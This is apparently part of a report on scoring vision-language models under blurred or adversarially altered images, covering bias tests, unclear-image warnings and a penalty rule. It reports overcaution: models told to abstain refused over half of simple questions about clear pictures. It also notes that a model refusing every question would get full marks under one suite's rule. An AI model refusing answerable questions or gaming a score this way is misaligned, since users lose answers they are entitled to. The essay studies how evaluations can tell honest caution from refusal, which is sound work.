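Image corruption could make a model more biased, or it could improve the model's score on a bias test. If unclear pictures make models rely on habits of language, they may also make them rely on stereotypes, such as the assumption that a blurred woman in a hospital is a nurse. But the right answer in VHELM's bias test is always "unclear", so blur could improve a model's score simply because the model sees less and gives that answer more often. A tester could check for this by adding questions whose answers are visible in the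 picture.

Even if corruption lowered scores equally for every group, the result might not be fair in practice. People with cheap phones or slow connections probably send worse pictures, so they would encounter errors more often.

### Saying that the picture is unclear

A model that can't read a picture should usually say so. Zhang and colleagues counted how often models mentioned poor quality, noise or alteration when they described the images in MultiTrust's two adversarial tasks, which have 100 images each:

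| Model | Attack aimed at any error | Attack aimed at a chosen error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 29% | 64% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 15% | 27% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 6% | 22% |
| Claude 3 | 2% | 14% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0% | 0% |
| Average of 21 models | 3.2% | 9.1% |

The second kind of attack leaves more visible traces, which probably explains the higher rates. This count doesn't cover ordinary blur, which models might warn about more or less often.

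Zhang and colleagues regard warnings that an image is hard to make out as a form of robustness, but their formula gives no direct credit for them. In one example, GPT-4V described an altered picture of a panda as low in resolution and hard to make out, while another model, LVIS-Instruct4V, reported flowers or plants. Neither named the panda, so both answers counted as wrong. In the task where the attacker chooses which wrong object the model should name, a warning helps only because the model avoids naming that object.

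In the first task, GPT-4V named the right object in 31% of the images and gave a warning in 29%. If it never did both for the same image, full credit for warnings would raise its score on that task to 60% and its overall adversarial score by almost ten points.

Scoring driving tests by accuracy can also make an honest model look worse. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) tested models on road scenes with 15 corruptions, then repeated the questions with the type of corruption named. Naming it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy for 14 of the 15 corruptions, with an average drop of eight points across all 15, while two LLaVA-1.5 models mostly changed little. The paper interprets this as a sign that GPT-4o recognises when the picture is too poor to answer from. That is plausible, but the longer question might have confused the model instead, and accuracy can't distinguish between these explanations.

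Corruption doesn't reliably make models more cautious, either. *MoHoBench* (2025) tested models on 1,000 questions that can't be answered from the accompanying pictures, so the honest response is to decline. Adding noise to the pictures lowered the refusal rate. *MoHoBench* suggests that a noisy picture still contains enough detail to give models a false impression of understanding.

### Crediting caution without rewarding refusal

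Telling models to be careful doesn't solve the problem. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (Gupta and Chakraborty, 2026) tested three models on questions about uncorrupted pictures, with and without an instruction to abstain when unsure. On POPE, the instruction raised the abstention rate from 0 to 56% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 6% to 36% for Phi-3-Vision, but only to 4% for LLaVA-1.6.

They then checked whether the models had stopped using the picture by measuring how much the score of each reply's first word changed when they corrupted the image. The score still depended on the image when a model abstained, so the models were apparently using visual information but still declining to answer. Some of those refusals may have been wise, because the abstention rates don't show how many of the original answers were wrong. But an abstention rate of more than half is very high for simple questions about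 clear pictures.

A scoring rule can make caution worthwhile only when the model is really unsure. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, "unclear" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points. A model whose chance of being right is p can expect

p − k(1 − p)

points from answering. This is above zero only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). With k = 1, answering pays off when the model is more than 50% sure, and with k = 3, when it is more than 75% sure. A higher penalty suits medicine labels better than holiday photographs.

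Here are three invented models on 100 blurred pictures, with k = 1:

| Model | Right | "Unclear" | Wrong | Accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60% | 20 |
| B | 55 | 35 | 10 | 55% | 45 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Model A has the highest accuracy, although it gives four times as many wrong answers as model B. Under the new rule, model B ranks first and model C, which refuses every question, scores zero. Model C would have received full marks under DecodingTrust's rule for questions about recent events.

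The rule still needs clean copies of the same pictures. If a model says "unclear" about a clean picture that people can read easily, the suite should count that as wrong. People should also check the corrupted copies, since "unclear" is the right response only when too little of the picture is left. Zhang and colleagues similarly write that models have to balance detecting interference with performing well on clean images. A suite could show that balance by publishing the shares of right, wrong and "unclear" answers for the clean and corrupted copies.
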